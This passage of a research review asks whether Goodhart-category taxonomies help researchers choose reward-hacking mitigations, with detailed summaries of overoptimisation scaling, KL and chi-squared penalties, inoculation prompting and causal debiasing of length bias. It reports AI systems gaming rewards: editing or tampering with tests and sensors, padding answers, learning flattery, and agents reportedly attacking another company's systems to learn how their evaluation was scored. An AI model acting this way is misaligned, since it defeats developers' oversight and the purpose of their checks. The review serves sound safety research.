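- a reduced reward for cheating
- telling the model during training that it may cheat, then withdrawing that permission
- removing the cheating examples before training starts

All four remedies brought hacking below 20%, but their side effects differed widely. The model stopped producing correct answers under the stricter of two instructions. Removing the cheating examples gave the highest share of correct answers, about 78%. The team recommends this remedy when a developer can verify the training examples once in advance. Otherwise, they recommend the penalty, which only requires comparing files to detect tampering. Since all four remedies address the same failure, knowing its Goodhart category would not have helped to choose between them.

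The KL penalty is the only remedy in the sample with an obvious place in the taxonomy, among Garrabrant's remedies for extremal failures. Beigi and colleagues include it as a baseline and criticise it for restraining the model uniformly, without regard to which learned features cause the hacking. They do not argue that their failures belong to another category. Their own method breaks the reward into thousands of small features and flags those that contribute unusually much to known hacked answers. In one test, a model trained on the proxy alone had a gap of 1.86 between its proxy score and its true score. The KL penalty reduced the gap to 1.42, and penalising the flagged features reduced it to 0.41. The method requires a few hundred hacked examples to begin with, so it is of little help against a hack that nobody has anticipated.

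Papers outside the sample follow a similar pattern. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) divides reward hacking into six kinds and builds detectors to match. The detector for specification gaming compares the proxy reward with performance on the true objective. The detector for wireheading, in which a system interferes with its own reward signal, uses checksums and monitors for unauthorised access to the reward code. These detectors are quite different, so a developer needs to know the category to pick one. By contrast, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI agent that starts from the training record. The agent compares early and late answers, proposes a shortcut that might explain the difference, and raises an alert only if that explanation passes further checks.

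When researchers review earlier work on reward hacking, they often sort it by remedy. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) divides most existing efforts into those that make reward models more robust and those that restrain training. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses similar groups and adds a third for methods that transform the reward without retraining the reward model. Sorting by remedy suits researchers who have to explain what is new about their own.

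### Papers found by searching for the labels

The papers below were found by searching directly for the taxonomy. That search selects for papers that mention it, so these are examples and can't be used to estimate how often papers do so.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) names all four categories. It concerns MONA, a training method that limits how far ahead an agent plans so that the agent is less likely to learn multi-step hacks. In the test environment, the agent can tamper with a sensor. The related-work section cites Manheim and Garrabrant for a framework for why proxies diverge from goals, places the new work "downstream of this literature", and then moves on to the mitigation. This is a passing citation because the paper lists the categories without applying any of them. Sensor tampering would have been a natural candidate for causal Goodhart in Krakovna and Kumar's mapping.

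*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lists the taxonomy among its references, along with Harry Markowitz's 1952 paper on choosing an investment portfolio and a well-known method for handling uncertainty in reinforcement learning. Either of those two works could plausibly have led to a method that discounts uncertain rewards. So could regressional Goodhart, which also concerns noise in the proxy. The reference list doesn't show which of them prompted the idea, so it is evidence only of a passing citation.

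Three other papers from 2026 mention the taxonomy in places where one would not expect them to explain a choice of method. *The Compliance Gap* mentions it in an appendix, *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* refers to it under related work, and *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* cites it. All three seem most likely to be mentioning it in passing or using it for interpretation, but position is only weak evidence, since a team might well use an appendix to describe how it actually arrived at its method.

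*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* defines the labels more loosely and is the hardest paper in the group to grade. Its use of the labels could be inferential or selective if they determine what the detector looks for, but only interpretive if they describe the hacks it catches. The paper is left ungraded because there is no comparison of the detector with and without the labels.

A search for the labels also finds competing taxonomies. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that researchers often interpret reward hacking as a case of Goodhart's law, but it then describes a different taxonomy, by Alexander Pan and colleagues, that sorts faulty rewards into three types. A misweighted reward includes the right considerations in the wrong proportions. An ontological error uses the wrong measure for the right concept, and a scope error applies the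 right measure to too small a part of the problem. Unlike the Goodhart label "extremal," each type identifies the part of the reward that the designer needs to repair.

### What a count of labels can't show

Three papers are far too few to estimate a rate. If half of all papers on mitigating reward hacking used the taxonomy, a random sample of three would still have a one in eight chance of including none of them. Even if none of 12 sampled papers used it, the rate could be as high as about 22% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 10% would take 29 papers, none of which used it.

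The sample isn't random either. It consists of one search engine's results for one phrase, and all five papers concern language models. The search could easily miss researchers who think in terms of Goodhart's law but use a word like "overoptimisation", which Gao and colleagues put in their title. It also misses forum posts. The taxonomy and the most deliberate attempt to connect it with solutions both began as forum posts, so a count restricted to papers may overlook the people most likely to use the taxonomy.

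A larger sample would almost certainly require automated searching, and two of the four labels, "adversarial" and "causal", are awkward to search for. Beigi and colleagues call one of their methods "adversarial reward shaping", but it only penalises suspicious features. They also call a test condition "Synthetic Goodhart". Meek and colleagues use "causal interventions" to mean changes to a model's activations. A word count would include all of these as hits. "Regressional" and "extremal" are rarer words and would produce fewer false hits.

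Citations are also a poor guide to influence. *Status drives how we cite* (2020) surveyed thousands of authors in many fields about how much the references in their own papers had affected their research choices. They rated 53.6% of the references as a minor influence at most. An influence counted as major if it affected a core part of the paper, such as the choice of theory or method. The estimated chance of a major influence was 6.2% for a reference with one citation and 15.6% for one with 1,000. If the taxonomy is typical, most papers that cite it would have used the same method without it. A few would not, but readers may be unable to tell which ones from the text. These figures rely on authors' memories of their own motives, which could overstate or understate the influence.

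It is even harder to measure how often researchers use the categories without naming them in their papers. Wu and Tang note that denying a model permission to edit its tests is generally simpler than their own method, and that they allow the editing to study it. Khalifa and colleagues likewise advise developers to keep the tests in files that the model can't change. Much the same advice follows from Krakovna and Kumar's mapping, but neither team uses the category label. They may have had the taxonomy in mind, or locking the tests may be obvious to any programmer, and the papers would read the same either way.

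Labels are also easy to add at the end. Khalifa and colleagues could add one sentence, with a citation, describing test tampering as causal Goodhart without changing any experiment or recommendation in their paper. In a sample of three papers, that sentence would raise the share that name a category from zero to a third.

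## Do researchers choose methods by Goodhart category?

In their 2022 study of overoptimisation, Gao and colleagues discuss each of the four Goodhart categories and apply it to their own measurements. No better-documented use of the taxonomy was found for this question. The study used GPT-3 models, which are now several generations old, so it is part of the field's history, but it shows in detail what the categories contributed and at what stage.

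### The overoptimisation experiments

Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges because human judgements are expensive. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. The team used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the results. They could then optimise against a proxy and check the gold score at any point.

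They optimised by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning (RL). They measured how far the answers had moved from the starting model's with the square root of the KL divergence, d. For best-of-n sampling, d depends only on n, the number of answers drawn, and is about 2.4 when n is 1,000.

Under both methods the gold score first rose and then fell, and two simple curves described it well:

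gold score under best-of-n = d × (α − β × d)

gold score under RL = d × (α − β × log d)

In the best-of-n curve, α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly the improvement wears off. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score would peak at 1 when d = 2, which takes about 150 answers, and return to zero at d = 4. Halving β would double both the peak score and the d at which it occurs. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so a developer could optimise harder against them before the gold score started to fall.

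The team found these curves by trying several forms and keeping the ones that fitted best. They chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. This was a real advance prediction, but the maximum d rose only from about 2.4 to 3.2.

No category influenced the choice of curves, reward models or optimisation methods. The taxonomy comes up only in the discussion, and one of the results is in tension with Garrabrant's advice. The team tried a KL penalty, one of his remedies for extremal Goodhart. At any given distance from the starting model, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so it helped no more than stopping the training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Still, they left the penalty out of all their other RL runs because of its measured effect, even though in the discussion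 they attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart.

### What the categories added

Gao and colleagues relied most on regressional Goodhart. If noise were the only problem, and the noise were normally distributed or confined to a narrow range, the shrinkage formula from the worked example implies that the gold score should always rise with the proxy score. In the experiments, the gold score eventually fell. They conclude that either the noise breaks those assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect is present. This is inferential use because the conclusion depends on the regressional model.

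The inference leaves two possible explanations, extremal Goodhart and heavy-tailed noise, and choosing between them is a matter of interpretation. Gao and colleagues expect extremal Goodhart to explain most of the fall, because optimisation pushes answers outside the range the reward model trained on. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They had seen overlong answers in other experiments, but they did not test this explanation against heavy-tailed noise. They could have checked whether the gold score ever fell below the starting model's average, which independent noise can't cause in best-of-n sampling. The fitted curve does fall below that average if you extend it far enough, but they draw no conclusion about noise from this.

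They also match categories to the coefficients. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, so they read the gap between its slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart, and they read β as mostly extremal Goodhart. On this reading, larger reward models have a smaller β because they handle unfamiliar answers better. This matching is also interpretive, since the curves would give the same predictions without it. Two results weaken the reading. A straight line fit the proxy scores poorly. And if α reflects noise, a larger and presumably less noisy reward model should have a higher α, but under RL α hardly changed with the reward model's size.

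Gao and colleagues treat causal Goodhart as a generalisation of regressional Goodhart and expect the two to look alike in their data. Suppose informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A reward model may then learn to reward length, and optimisation will produce longer answers that are no better.

Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart is whether the failure disappears when you sample instead of intervening. That test might have given the team a sharper prediction. Best-of-n sampling only picks among answers the starting model already gives, while RL changes the model itself, so a causal failure could appear under RL but not under best-of-n. This prediction is debatable, because RL can also be seen as making some of the starting model's answers more likely. The team had data for comparing the two methods. At first, RL needed a larger rise in the proxy score than best-of-n did to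 reach the same gold score, but it later reached a higher peak. They report this difference without connecting it to causal Goodhart.

Their most practical conclusion concerns repeated rounds of RLHF, in which developers collect fresh human feedback and retrain the reward model after each stretch of training. Suppose a developer splits a total distance d into k equal rounds. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round earns (d/k) × (α − β × log(d/k)), and the total is:

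gold score after k rounds = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

Using k rounds instead of one gains the developer β × d × log k. With α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 10, one long round yields about 4.2 and four short ones yield about 7.7. Because the gain doesn't depend on α, Gao and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds don't reduce the effects α captures, such as regressional Goodhart.

That conclusion depends largely on the assumption that α stays the same. The algebra sets the limit, and the category only names the error that remains, so this use is closer to interpretive than to inferential. The conclusion could have led to selective use, because a developer who believed it would have a reason to build a less noisy reward model instead of running another round, but Gao and colleagues don't take that step.

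Gao and colleagues used adversarial Goodhart to caution readers against extrapolating from their whole study. By this category they meant that the model actively manipulates the proxy, which they thought their models were too weak to do. They warned that later models might become capable of it and that the curves might then break down. This is inferential use, because the category covers a failure that their data could not contain and so limits what the data can support. By July 2026, models were no longer too weak. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluator METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems, apparently mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored.

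### What later researchers did with these results

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) indirectly tested the claim about repeated rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They ran four rounds with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, proxies of 70 or 160 million, and a language model of 410 million. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive beyond that point with every method they tried for combining the feedback data, as long as each round restarted from the original language model. The improvement slowed after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained in every setup they tried.

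Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. That undermines the assumption of constant coefficients, because Gao and colleagues had themselves found that more data improves gold scores and reduces overoptimisation. If a developer keeps the old data, repeated rounds might well reduce noise too. Wolf and colleagues did not estimate α and β, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributed to the improvement.

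Their results also cast doubt on the assumption that distances add up across rounds. That assumption would fit a developer who starts each round from the latest version of the language model, but this option did worst in the experiments. The model overoptimised in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Restarting from the original model worked better. However, every round was full length, whereas Gao and colleagues had imagined splitting a fixed distance into shorter rounds.

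Wolf and colleagues compared options for combining the data, combining the reward models, and choosing where to restart the language model. They name no Goodhart category in their main text. A developer deciding whether to keep old comparisons can use their results without classifying the old reward model's errors by Goodhart category.

Gao and colleagues' curves also inform the method in *EPIG-Tree* (2026), which decides how many alternative continuations a model should explore during RL. Exploring more of them means optimising harder, so the fullest version of the method subtracts a penalty from the expected benefit. The penalty is β times d² if the method mainly picks the best branch, and β times d × log d if it behaves more like RL. The same terms bend the two curves downwards.

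A designer needs a value for β to use this correction, but doesn't need to know that Gao and colleagues associated β with extremal Goodhart. The correction is untested with larger proxy rewards. In *EPIG-Tree*, the correction drops to zero when the reward is exact or verifiable, which is risky if "verifiable" includes tests that the model can rewrite.

### A stopping rule from geometry

Other researchers reached their methods from different starting points. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) used geometry to explain why the true reward often rises and then falls, and derived a rule for when to stop training.

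They describe each policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, as a point in space. The point's coordinates show how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The points for all possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction. The true reward and the proxy are two directions with an angle between them.

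Training moves the point in the proxy's direction. As long as the point is inside the shape and the angle is below 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. Eventually the point reaches a face and slides along it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Moving in that direction may lower the true reward while the proxy keeps rising. Each new face slows the proxy's rise, so this danger grows as training continues.

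To use the stopping rule, the designer needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the two rewards. Training should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its maximum rate. If θ is 30 degrees, sin θ is one half. When the proxy is rising at half its maximum rate, the point is moving at 60 degrees to the proxy's direction. A true reward another 30 degrees away would be at a right angle to the movement and would have stopped improving. If the proxy were rising any more slowly, the true reward could be falling.

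Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random decision problems with up to 512 states. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 results. The stopping rule prevented all of these drops, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it is designed for the worst true reward that the limit allows. The loss was smaller when the angle θ was small. If the designer underestimates θ, the result can be as bad as training without the rule. The team therefore recommends the rule mainly for cases where avoiding a fall is essential.

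Goodhart's law clearly influenced this work, since Karwowski and colleagues credit it with giving them a new perspective on reward hacking, but the four categories did not. Karwowski and colleagues cite Manheim and Garrabrant once, for elaborating on the law. Their method is consistent with Garrabrant's advice for extremal Goodhart, which is to stop short of extreme proxy values. But a designer following that advice would still have to work out where to stop, which is the problem Karwowski and colleagues solved.

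"Extremal" may not even be the right label. The team made its proxies by mixing the true reward with a second, random reward, which closely resembles the regressional model of a goal plus noise. Garrabrant advises taking the highest proxy score in purely regressional cases, but doing so would have lost some true reward in about a fifth of these results. The geometric account predicts when this can happen, so the team didn't need to decide which category applied.

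### A penalty from a new definition

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, began by asking what should count as reward hacking. They defined it relative to a base policy, which is how the system behaves before optimisation. A proxy has to correlate with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. Training a system to maximise the exact opposite of the true reward would also lower the true reward, but it doesn't count as reward hacking because the opposite of a goal isn't a reasonable proxy for it.

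In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers, and the designer wants short commutes. Average speed is a reasonable proxy, because in normal driving higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept traffic on the highway moving freely while the drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

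Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on how much the true reward improves:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy, and r is the correlation between the two rewards. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new behaviour departs from the base policy's. Suppose r is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25 standard deviations, so the true reward may have fallen. Because of this bound, the team trained on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to the square root of χ². The penalty should be larger when the correlation is weaker.

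Their penalty grows much faster than the usual KL penalty in RLHF when the system does something that was very rare under the base policy. It also covers the situations the system gets into, whereas the KL penalty only compares the choices made in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy gives similar doses at every step, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

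The table gives the median true reward from five training runs. Higher is better, including for negative numbers.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
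| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not run |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The new penalty did better than the KL penalty in all five environments, but by very different amounts. It achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward for glucose control, and about 11% for pandemic policy. The chatbot gives single answers, so there are no later situations to compare and the second difference disappears. The new penalty's remaining advantage over KL for the chatbot was smaller than the variation between KL runs. The table also makes every penalty look better than it would in practice, because it uses whichever strength gave the best true reward, and a designer who can't measure the true reward can't tune a penalty that way.

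The reasoning behind Laidlaw and colleagues' method is the closest here to a Goodhart category. They explain that optimisation leads to unfamiliar situations where the correlation between the proxy and the true reward breaks down, which is nearly the definition of extremal Goodhart. Yet they don't name the category, and they cite Manheim and Garrabrant once, in a list of works that treat reward hacking as a case of Goodhart's law. If they had started from the category, Garrabrant's advice would have pointed them to regularisation, which RLHF developers were already using. Their contribution was to work out which kind of regularisation gives a guarantee. The KL and χ² penalties are both remedies for extremal Goodhart, so the category doesn't distinguish between them.

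Their definition also divides failures differently from the taxonomy. Independent noise in best-of-n sampling would not count as reward hacking, because the selected answers are no worse on average than randomly chosen ones.

### Asking for the hack during training

The methods discussed so far try to limit how much a system exploits its proxy. Inoculation prompting instead accepts that the training signal rewards hacking, and tries to change what the model learns from it. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Inoculation Prompting* because better oversight is sometimes too expensive or unavailable. If the training examples contain hacks, the developer adds a request for the hack to each training prompt and removes the request after training, hoping the model will learn to hack only when asked.

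In the main coding experiment, every training solution was a hack that passed the one visible test by returning a fixed value. The inoculated prompts asked for code that works on the provided test and fails on everything else. Wichers and colleagues then gave the trained model ordinary prompts and checked its solutions against two further tests. Inoculated models hacked less and solved more problems than models trained on the same solutions with ordinary prompts. With two of the four inoculation prompts, they solved more problems than the model had before training, probably because it still learned to write valid code and follow instructions. Prompts with unrelated instructions worked much worse, so changing the prompt alone does not explain the benefit.

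The same approach worked in three very different settings:

- restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambience went with a high rating, so that a model could learn to rate by that word
- maths problems in which the user was always right, which taught the model to agree with users who were wrong
- replies to online posts that were persuasive but also abusive

It can be sensitive to wording, though. In the maths setting, telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced unwarranted agreement, but "respond as if" was much less effective. A developer can improve the odds of choosing an effective prompt by first checking which ones bring out the bad behaviour most strongly in the untrained model. In four cases, the correlation between how strongly a prompt did this and how well it worked as an inoculation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. In a fifth, none of the prompts brought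 out any hacking before training, so the check was useless.

All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and Wichers and colleagues left RL for later work. Khalifa and colleagues used a version of the same idea in RL when they temporarily allowed their model to cheat.

The protection may also be less complete than it appears in tests with ordinary prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined a related use of inoculation, against emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. Earlier researchers had reduced the problem by telling the model during training that it was a malicious assistant. In the new experiments, GPT-4.1 was trained in the same way on insecure code, and the bad behaviour came back under several other system prompts (the standing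 instructions a developer gives a model), including a harmless one.

The Goodhart categories seem unlikely to have led anyone to inoculation prompting. Garrabrant's remedies change the proxy, limit how hard the designer optimises it, or try to keep others from exploiting it. Inoculation prompting leaves the training signal alone and changes the instructions to match what that signal rewards. Wichers and colleagues also applied it to failures that would probably be classified differently. Causal Goodhart fits the restaurant reviews quite well, since mentioning the ambience doesn't make a review positive. The abusive replies are harder to classify, because the training examples simply contained something the developer did not want.

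### The closest case to selective use

None of these researchers used a category to choose a method, and five arXiv queries found no clear case of anyone else doing so. That is only weak evidence that no one does, because the search was small and didn't cover forums.

Even researchers who know the Goodhart categories may prefer a different classification for a specific failure. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* names all four categories as background but classifies the sensor tampering in its test environment using a separate taxonomy of reward tampering.

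*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay by Garrabrant and Abram Demski on agents that are part of the world they act in, comes closest to using the categories to choose methods. They start from each category and look for a suitable response. For regressional Goodhart they recommend "just use Bayes", advice that Demski has since withdrawn. For extremal Goodhart they turn to quantilisation, because typical outputs are safe and the danger comes from optimising too hard.

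But the two diagnoses don't lead to clearly separate methods. Demski and Garrabrant say a Bayesian solution would also handle extremal Goodhart in principle, provided the designer's probabilities reflect the risks well enough. They were writing about idealised agents and had no system to train, so they never had to choose between methods.

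## Does knowing the category settle which method to use?

A developer with a real reward model has to choose a method. Suppose the model gives long answers higher scores because they are long, a common fault in RLHF. Human raters often prefer the longer of two answers, perhaps because it looks more thorough. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if the longer answer wins 80% of the comparisons, a reward model can predict 80% of them correctly just by counting words. A language model trained on that score soon learns to pad its answers.

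### Three labels for one fault

The fault is regressional if some answers are longer for reasons unrelated to their quality, such as a chatty opening, and the reward model rewards the extra length. It is extremal if extra length usually helps up to a point, say about 200 words, and rarely helps after that, but a reward model trained on short answers keeps rewarding it. It is causal if length and quality share a cause. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative.

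Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate both extremal and causal Goodhart. This is consistent, because one reward model can have all of these problems at once. But Garrabrant recommends a different fix for each.

| Label | Assumption about length | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | It varies independently of quality | Make the reward model less noisy, for example with more ratings |
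| Extremal | It helps up to a point | Cap the length, or keep the language model near its starting point |
| Causal | It accompanies quality without producing it | Stop length from affecting the score |

The wrong method could leave the problem in place or discard useful information. If raters prefer long answers, more ratings will teach the reward model that preference more precisely. A 500-word cap would not prevent a 100-word answer from being padded to 400. And if users want 200 words instead of 20, a reward model that ignores length has lost a useful signal.

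### Four causal repairs

Several teams have treated the fault as causal, borrowing ideas from causal inference in statistics. They built quite different things.

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) add a penalty while training the reward model to discourage it from favouring long answers. They sort answers into bins by length and penalise differences in the distribution of scores between each pair of bins. One version pools all the answers, and another applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers. Language models trained with either version had better win rates than those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

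Their clearest numbers concern flattery. In the training data, the phrase "Yes, you are right" opened the preferred answer 80% of the time and the rejected answer 20% of the time. With an ordinary reward model, the language model went on to use the phrase in all 50 sampled answers to 92.67% of the test questions. The pooled penalty reduced this to 62.64%, and the separate one to 19.78%. (The user's suggested answer was always correct in this experiment, so it measures a verbal habit more than dishonest agreement.)

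But the separate penalty was not always better. In models trained to classify film reviews, the pooled penalty raised average accuracy on reviews without the biasing concept from 74% to 88%, while the separate penalty lowered it to 61%. On restaurant reviews, both raised it from 69% to at least 97%. So a developer who had correctly diagnosed a causal fault would still have had to try both penalties.

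This method works only on a bias that the developer has named in advance. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid that requirement in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. Their method, CausalRM, splits the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the reward from only one of them. A second predictor is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, while the representation is trained to make that predictor fail. The two parts together must be enough to reconstruct the original representation, so the model can't just discard information.

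CausalRM may not separate causes from mere correlates, because it pushes anything that predicts preferences into the part that sets the reward, and length may predict them very well. But it did better in tests than one would expect from this objection. When Yang and colleagues added a stock opening phrase mostly to the preferred training answers, CausalRM's average accuracy on familiar kinds of dialogue fell by 1.7 percentage points, against 11.4 for an ordinary reward model. On maths problems, its average reward barely varied with answer length, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across length groups. Language models trained with it got 74.0% of familiar maths problems right, compared with 67.8% for those trained with the ordinary reward model.

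The ordinary reward models in the maths experiment penalised long solutions, which is the opposite of the fault assumed here. A developer who added a length penalty out of habit would have made this worse.

In *RRM*, Liu and colleagues change the training data instead. They add comparisons that include answers written for other prompts. An answer to the actual prompt beats an off-topic one, and two off-topic answers tie. Long or heavily formatted answers now appear among the losers and the ties, so the reward model can't rely on length or formatting as much. Suppose each original comparison comes with four new ones, and the longer answer wins half of the new ones. Picking the longer answer would then predict the winner 56% of the time, down from 80%.

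The new data raised the reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark from 80.61% to 84.15%. For language models trained with the reward model, the win rate adjusted for answer length rose from 33.46% to 52.49%. But the original comparisons are still in the data, so the preference for length is diluted and may not disappear.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, do not change how the reward model is trained. They look for neurons whose activity rises or falls with length or one of four other features, such as bold text. When the reward model scores an answer, they fix those neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values.

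The neuron method avoids the loss of accuracy that a length penalty usually causes, partly because it changes very little. When the better answer was shorter, a length penalty raised one reward model's accuracy from 77.9% to 85.1%, while the neuron method raised it to only 78.0%. When the better answer was longer, the penalty lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 93.5%, while the neuron method left it about the same.

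The team then used a different reward model to train a Llama model. The neuron method raised its plain win rate from 47.5% to 50.1%, and the length penalty lowered it to 40.2%. The penalty did better on the win rate adjusted for length, with 44.5% against 41.9% for the neuron method. The neuron method left the answers as long as before. A developer whose users complain about long answers would probably prefer the penalty, even though it is cruder.

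### Where the category does settle the choice

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) simulates the length fault. A hidden variable, user engagement, raises both the quality of an answer's content and its length, but people's ratings depend only on content. The reward model's inputs are the length and a noisy measure of the content, and a standard regression gives length a weight of about 0.53. Padding an answer by 10 units therefore raises its predicted rating by about 5.3 without changing its real rating. After a causal adjustment, the weight falls to about 0. This is correct because Fokoué built the simulation so that length has no effect, which a developer with real ratings wouldn't know.

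The spurious weight on length requires both the shared cause and noise in the content measure. If the content measure were perfect, length would add no information and the regression would give it no weight. So removing noise from the measure, which is the fix for regressional Goodhart, would also fix this causal problem.

Whether the developer should remove the length weight depends on how they use the score. Suppose engagement, the rest of quality and the rest of length each have a variance of 1, and the noise in the content measure has a variance of 1.7. These values are invented, but they reproduce the weight of 0.53. If the developer draws 100 answers from an unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest score, its real rating will be about 5.5 points above average with the length weight and 5.2 without it. Length helps here because the long answers in the pool are long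 for the usual reasons. Once the developer trains the language model on the score, the model can learn to raise its score by padding its answers.

This is the strongest argument that the categories help in choosing a method. By applying Garrabrant's distinction between sampling and intervening, the developer knows to keep the length weight for best-of-n sampling and remove it for RL. The categories also help the developer decide whether to buy more ratings. As Wang and colleagues explain, more data reduces the error from having too few examples, but not the error from a spurious correlation in the examples.

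### Testing a real reward model

To run the sampling test, a developer could collect long and short answers from an unchanged language model and ask people which are better. The developer would then pad the short answers without adding content and ask again. If people prefer the naturally long answers but padding the short ones doesn't improve their results, length is correlated with quality but doesn't cause it.

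Padding an answer is fairly easy, but Wang and colleagues note how difficult it is to produce a 50-word version of a 100-word answer that differs only in length. The developer can't always rely on existing comparisons instead. Liu and colleagues prove this with an extreme case in which length and quality rise exactly in step, so a reward model that uses only quality and one that also uses length fit the data equally well.

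Gao and colleagues' account of causal Goodhart doesn't fit the sampling test. They say that selecting for a feature that only shares a cause with quality does not raise the gold score. But choosing the longest of ten existing answers will usually produce a more informative one. The failure should appear only when something makes the answers longer without adding information. They also treat independent noise as a special case of causal Goodhart, and noise causes problems under sampling too.

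A developer using their definition would therefore expect causal failures in best-of-n sampling, while one using Garrabrant's would rule them out. Their gold score did fall under best-of-n sampling, so by Garrabrant's definition something other than causal Goodhart must have contributed.

The developer could test for purely regressional Goodhart by checking whether the winners of best-of-1,000 sampling are worse on average than randomly chosen answers. Independent noise can't cause such a drop, so finding one would rule out pure noise. Detecting a drop of 0.2 standard deviations with 80% probability would take about 390 ratings of each kind of answer, which many developers could afford. Finding no drop would prove much less, since quality may have peaked and begun to fall but still be above the random average.

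Both tests depend on the raters. Shinoda and colleagues give an example in which a long, well-formatted answer attributes autumn colours to an invented "autumn hormone", while a short one explains them correctly. Their reward model preferred the false answer. A hurried rater might do the same, and the test would then miss the model's error. Expert raters would help, and so would questions whose answers a program can check.

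### One category, two kinds of error

Even a correct result from these tests can fail to settle which method to use. The clearest example is the KL penalty, because its usefulness depends on how often extreme errors occur (the tail of the error distribution).

Suppose one reward model has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Another has power-law errors, which have a similar standard deviation of about 0.87 and a 1/t³ chance of exceeding any value t above 1. An error above 10 occurs about once in 10²³ answers with the normal distribution, but once in 1,000 with the power law.

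Suppose the language model raises its average reward by 10 by exploiting errors alone. If the errors are normally distributed, its KL divergence from the starting model must be at least 50. If they follow the power law, the model can behave as before 99% of the time and give an answer with an error above 1,000 the other 1% of the time, and the KL divergence is only about 0.15. If it instead gives an answer with an error above a million once in 100,000 answers, the divergence falls to about 0.0003. The KL penalty then barely increases, and nearly all the answers are as good as before.

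This is the mechanism behind Kwa and colleagues' result on heavy-tailed error. They also proved that weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper bound. Both reward models in the example add independent noise to the goal, so both faults are regressional, yet the penalty works for one and can fail for the other.

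Training won't necessarily find the low-penalty exploit, and Kwa and colleagues think other outcomes are more likely under a fixed penalty. A developer could also prevent the exploit by capping the reward, but this has risks when the true goal is heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading system with a capped reward would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

Knowing the tail weight doesn't settle which method to use either. The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, and light-tailed error that is independent of quality shouldn't cause overoptimisation, yet Gao and colleagues observed it in OpenAI's reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error depends on quality, though OpenAI's models may also have had heavier tails. Padding would create such a dependence, because it raises the score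 while making the answer worse.

### Sorting by what happens to the goal

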